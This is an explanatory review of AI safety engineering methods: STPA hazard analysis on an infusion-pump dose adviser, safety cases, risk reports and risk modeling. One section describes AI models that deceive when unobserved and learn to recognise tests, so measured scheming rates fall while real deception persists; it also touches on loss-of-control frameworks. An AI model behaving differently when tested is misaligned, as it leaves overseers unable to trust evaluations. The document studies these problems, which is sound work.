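In the third step, the analyst takes each control action and asks how it could lead to a hazard. There are four kinds of unsafe control action. For the adviser's recommendations, each of these examples could make the drug flow too fast:

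| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The adviser doesn't recommend a lower rate when the patient's kidneys stop clearing the drug |
| Unsafe when given | It recommends a rate for 154 kilograms when the patient weighs 154 pounds |
| Too early, too late or out of order | It recommends the lower rate hours after the blood test that called for it |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It keeps recommending the high starting rate after the starting dose is complete |

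The last step is to find causal scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might happen. The adviser might miss the kidney problem because the laboratory sends results only twice a day, because the adviser's training data included few patients with failing kidneys, or because the vendor's latest update treats a missing result as normal. Analysts can use each scenario to write a more specific constraint. For example, the adviser must not recommend a rate based on a kidney test more than four hours old, and the hospital must retest the adviser before accepting an update.

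New constraints can create new hazards, so the analyst has to repeat the steps. An adviser that gives no advice without a recent blood test could delay an urgent drug. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with infusions in intensive care. Under the rules, nurses must wait for a written prescription, but in an emergency a doctor may tell them to start the drug and write the prescription later. An AI system that required the written prescription first could keep nurses from following that instruction.

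### STPA on real AI systems

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three kinds of AI system. The first was a statistical model, under development in the Netherlands, that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The second was an algorithm, part of a Canadian project, that learns to adjust a diabetic patient's insulin without human approval. The third was the image generators that artists use to make storyboards. The lead author met two researchers monthly for eight months about the insulin system, and interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15 about the image generators.

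The researchers sorted 14 losses into three categories. Two are safety-critical (death or injury of a baby or a diabetic patient), seven concern performance, such as lost time or reputation, and five are what they call sociotechnical, such as lost privacy or diversity. They then wrote a guideline called PHASE based on their experience.

They found that an AI system's place in the control structure can change even if the system itself doesn't. Its developers may describe the sepsis alarm as an aid to doctors, but if a hospital requires doctors to act on it, the alarm in effect controls the doctors. They also found that a doctor may trust an imperfect alarm too much or misread it, a hazard that an audit of the model's accuracy would miss. They extended the usual causal scenarios with one for AI, in which retraining or wider use changes what a system can do faster than people adjust the safeguards.

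These are useful additions, but the case studies don't test whether the developers made safer systems as a result or whether another method would have found the same hazards. One person did most of the analysis. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst's values affect the results and suggest that several different analysts compare their lists.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use STPA to examine how people could lose control of AI. They provide prompts about how AI could cause a loss of control for each part of a simple control loop. These parts include the controller's decision rule, its picture of the world, its sensors and the delays between them. They try the prompts on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

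In Barrett and colleagues' framework, control is lost whenever a system leaves its safety constraints, so a pump giving one overdose would count as a loss of control. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* defined the term much more narrowly, as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The prompts may well help a designer with ordinary failures of control, but Barrett and colleagues have not yet fully addressed systems that have several AI agents, improve themselves, or lack a single controller. OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which about 1,200 agents communicated with one another, would therefore fall outside the part they have worked out.

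### 1,159 hazards in a hiking app

STPA takes time and expertise. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) examined whether a language model could make it practical for everyday software. Their example was a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, they listed 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2.

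Reading all 1,159 hazards takes longer. At ten minutes each, it would take 193 hours, or nearly five working weeks. Some entries also add little. For the loss "lack of personalization", one hazard is that the system "does not support user customization", which is almost the same statement.

The researchers then designed controls for three of the 50 hazards: poor personalisation, the lack of a monitoring dashboard, and the lack of a way for users to withdraw consent. They designed none for another hazard on the list, that the app might recommend trails in dangerous conditions, which seems much more likely to kill someone. This isn't evidence of negligence, because they were illustrating a method and not preparing the app for release, but it does show that listing many hazards doesn't ensure that people attend to the worst one.

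The clearest improvement came from examining one control action closely. The team had planned a dashboard for monitoring the app, but in STPA's later steps they found that nothing ensured anyone would look at it. They added automatic alerts, a process for removing false alarms, and a monthly check on the person responsible. Hong and colleagues warn that the analysis quickly becomes unmanageable and can feel like paperwork.

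Researchers could test whether longer hazard lists make systems safer by giving similar projects different methods for finding hazards and comparing their later accidents, but serious accidents are too rare for quick results. An easier check is to count how many later accidents were on the original list. Even a complete list may not help if reviewers don't follow up the right entry, as happened with the Mars Polar Lander.

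Two analysts working separately could also estimate how many hazards both had missed, by a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second analyst has found 60 percent of the first one's hazards. If that is also the second analyst's success rate overall, the total is

30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 hazards.

Together the two analysts have found 46 hazards, so about four are missing. But if both had asked the same language model, their lists would overlap more. With 29 hazards in common, they would have found 41 between them, and the estimated total would also fall to about 41, so they would wrongly conclude that their list was complete.

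### Claims, arguments and evidence

Many industries use safety cases to show that their controls on hazards are sufficient, which a list of hazards and controls doesn't show by itself. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Other British industries followed after their own disasters, most recently high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

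Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain the three elements. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is something that establishes relevant facts, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A small part of a safety case for the pump might look like this:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The AI adviser can't make the pump exceed the hospital's maximum rate for the selected drug |
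| Argument | The pump checks every rate against a stored maximum that the adviser has no means of changing |
| Evidence | A review of the design, and 3,000 tests in which the pump refused an excessive rate every time |

This is a fairly strong case for a narrow claim. By the 3/T bound, the tests support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and the design review gives reason to expect a much lower one. But the claim doesn't cover an infusion rate that is below the maximum but still wrong for a frail patient, or a bag that the pharmacy made ten times too strong. To claim that the adviser's recommendations are safe for each patient, the hospital would need evidence about the model itself, which is much harder to get.

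Lee and colleagues give some of the reasons. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and there may be no agreed right answer to test it against. If the adviser runs on another company's model, that company might update the model without the hospital's knowledge. The hospital would then have a safety case for a version it no longer used.

### The BIG argument

Habli and colleagues want a single safety case to connect a model's technical properties to the people it could harm. They call their four-part structure the BIG argument, for "balanced, integrated and grounded". It balances safety against other values such as privacy, combines technical and social evidence, and keeps established safety practices.

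| Part | What it argues | Example for the dose adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | The benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's freedom are fairly shared | No group of patients bears the risk without benefiting |
| System | The whole system is safe enough, inside and outside its intended conditions | Nurses can still treat patients if the adviser stops working |
| Purpose-specific model | The model meets the safety requirements for its task | Its recommendations are accurate enough for patients with kidney disease |
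| General-purpose model | Any general-purpose model underneath has no uncontrolled dangerous abilities | Hostile prompts can't get around its safeguards |

One of their examples traces a hazard all the way into a model's training. A model had learned from hospital records to recommend doses of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Sudden changes in dose can be dangerous. In 2,160 comparisons, clinicians had made a large change 60 times (3 percent), but the model recommended one 756 times (35 percent). The researchers changed the information the model received and added a penalty during training:

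penalty = λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0).

Changes of up to 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute carry no penalty. Above that, the penalty grows with the size of the change. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. After retraining, the model recommended a large change 170 times (8 percent).

This is good engineering because a clinical hazard led directly to a measurable requirement. But the new rate was still almost three times the clinicians' rate, and the comparison used past cases, so it can't show whether more patients would survive. A patient may also occasionally need a sudden change.

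The part about general-purpose models is the least developed. Habli and colleagues base it on a 2024 proposal by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, which lets a developer argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy enough not to try, or that credible AI advisers vouch for its safety. Habli and colleagues say this research was at an early stage and had not yet been independently scrutinized.

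### Has frontier AI borrowed only the name?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, are harsher about safety cases for the most advanced models. Researchers such as Clymer justify using safety cases for AI by pointing to their success in aviation and nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues reply that this justification works only if AI developers adopt those industries' methods as well as the term. In those industries, a safety case records how engineers managed risk from the first design until the system's retirement. AI safety cases mostly argue, once a model has been built, that tests found nothing bad enough to prevent its release.

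They compare this with aircraft engines. Manufacturers test what happens when a bird hits an engine, but the engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design. A comparable safety case for an AI model would cover choices such as whether to remove information about weapons from the training data, and whether to use a design whose reasoning people can't read. They also find mistakes in how the cases are built. In one template, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, without an argument connecting the two.

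*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) is one of the papers being criticised. It does mention that some industries start a safety case before building the system and update it throughout the system's life, though its main example is the release decision. It argues that safety cases put the burden of proof on the developer, since a system counts as unsafe until there is a convincing argument that it is safe. Writing the argument down also exposes hidden assumptions, and developers can choose whatever evidence suits a new kind of model, whereas a fixed set of rules might be out of date within a year.

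Buhl and colleagues sketch what a safety case for an AI system could look like. Its objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million. The argument is that the model lacks certain dangerous abilities, and the evidence consists of test results, experts' opinions on which abilities matter, attempts by outsiders to break the model, and forecasts of improvements after release. None of this could establish a probability as low as 1 in 10 million. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and don't claim that it would be sufficient. They also say that reliable safety cases for much more dangerous future systems will require new techniques.

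Feakins and colleagues seem right about what the frontier literature has emphasised, but their example doesn't prove a system safe either. The example considers deceptive behaviour and help with weapons, and divides the controls into development, deployment and later monitoring. Its evidence comes from published research rather than the history of a particular model. They also note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would appear to be infinite. They think the ALARP rule helps with this, but no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite loss.

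### Safety cases or risk reports?

There is little evidence that safety cases work, even in the industries that use them. Buhl and colleagues say that practitioners mostly consider them effective. Habli and colleagues support the method but concede that companies adopt it because it seems sensible, not because studies have shown that it helps. They also cite the inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, which showed how a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise.

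In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt predicts that emphasizing safety cases will mostly lead companies to write bad ones. He doesn't expect strong action to follow when a case turns out to be bad. He also thinks the emphasis would make employees less likely to look for evidence of danger. He would rather have companies publish risk reports, which collect the evidence for and against current and near-future catastrophic risk.

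Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case should involve collecting evidence about risk throughout development, which removes part of the disagreement. Greenblatt thinks companies should probably try to write a safety case and include it in the risk report for others to criticise. But his point about incentives also applies to a proper safety case, because the people who write it usually want a particular answer. Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers consider the case that a system is dangerous alongside the case that it is safe. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities had considered and rejected such "risk cases". Their proponents had meant them to replace safety cases, so the rejection is a reason for caution but doesn't settle whether the two would work well together.

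Anthropic's first risk report ran to 104 pages, but thezvi noticed that it left out several risks. He proposed adding a section called "Risks Not Considered" that gives the reason for each omission. Adding such a section to a safety case would also take little work.

### Failures that tests don't reveal

Both kinds of document depend heavily on tests, but some failures are hard to find by testing. The former refinery engineer whose essay MIRI published distinguishes evident failures, which operators notice in normal use, from hidden ones, which they don't. A driver will notice a flat tyre but may not discover a flat spare until they need it. Hidden failures often affect emergency equipment, so operators tend to discover them when something else has already gone wrong.

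Engineers deal with hidden failures by testing equipment regularly. Suppose the pump's maximum-rate check silently stops working once in 20 years on average. If the hospital tests it once a year, a fault lasts six months on average before anyone finds it, so the check is out of action for about

0.5 ÷ 20 = 2.5 percent of the time.

Monthly tests would reduce this to about 0.2 percent. The calculation assumes that the check works the same way in a test as on a patient.

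An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested than when it is in ordinary use. Developers sometimes put a model in an artificial situation where it has a reason to deceive them, to see whether it does. If they then train the model to pass such tests, it may become more honest, or it may get better at recognising the tests. In the second case, the model could still deceive people in ordinary use, but the tests would no longer detect it.

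Suppose a model deceives people 10 percent of the time when it thinks nobody is testing it, and never when it recognises a test. At first it recognises no tests, so the developers measure a rate of 10 percent. Training then teaches it to recognise nine tests in ten and changes nothing else. The measured rate falls to

0.1 × 10 percent = 1 percent,

while users still face a rate of 10 percent. A model that had really become ten times as honest would get the same test result.

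This affects one of Feakins and colleagues' examples. They cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, in which a training method reduced the measured rate of scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. They suggest that a developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. The method may well have made the models safer, but neither the fall in the measured rate nor more tests of the same kind would establish the residual risk in real use.

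Developers can keep some tests out of training, make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work, and monitor models after release. All of these help, though a model generally good at recognising tests could recognise new ones too. The hospital has a better option for the infusion pump, because the maximum-rate check works even if the adviser behaves differently when tested.

### What risk models can add

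Test scores also have to be converted into estimates of risk before anyone can compare them with a safety threshold. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats an AI system's abilities as sources of risk and its test scores as inputs to a risk model. A risk model sets out the steps from a hazard to a harm and estimates the probability of each step and the size of the harm. The paper argues that safety cases should use the results as evidence.

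Even a rough risk model can show which abilities matter most. Suppose an attack has three steps, with success probabilities of 90, 90 and 1 percent. The whole attack succeeds 0.81 percent of the time. If AI makes the first step certain to succeed, the figure rises only to 0.9 percent. If AI instead raises the last step from 1 to 10 percent, it rises to 8.1 percent. Developers should therefore test most carefully whether an AI model helps with the last step, even if it improves the first more impressively.

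The absolute numbers are much less reliable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found problems with all three main sources of data. Benchmarks may show that an ability exists but not how often people will use it to do harm. Incident records are patchy and often lack information about whether AI was involved. Experts need data to calibrate their estimates, so those estimates share the weaknesses of the other two sources. As more attackers use AI, it will also become harder to know how successful they would have been without it.

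Most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent, which is seldom justified. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45. The effect can be large. Suppose an attack has five steps and experts give each a 50 percent chance of success with AI's help. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds

0.5⁵ ≈ 3 percent of the time.

But the experts may have chosen 50 percent because they don't know how capable the AI is. If it is equally likely to be a strong assistant that gets people through 90 percent of steps or a weak one that gets them through 10 percent, the probability is

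½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30 percent.

Each step still has a 50 percent chance, but the attack is about nine times as likely to succeed. Bayesian networks, which represent how one probability depends on others, can account for such links. But they need even more estimates, and their standard form can't represent feedback, such as defenders responding to a new kind of attack.

Jackson and colleagues describe the field as nascent, even though some of them developed the methods they review. For now, risk models seem most useful for comparing safeguards and finding which assumptions matter, and least useful for showing that the probability of a catastrophe is below 1 in 10 million.

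Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine estimates of risk with firm guarantees against the worst events. The pump's maximum rate is a small guarantee of this kind. Developers can't yet give a comparable guarantee for a general-purpose model because they don't understand its internal workings well enough to prove what it will never do.
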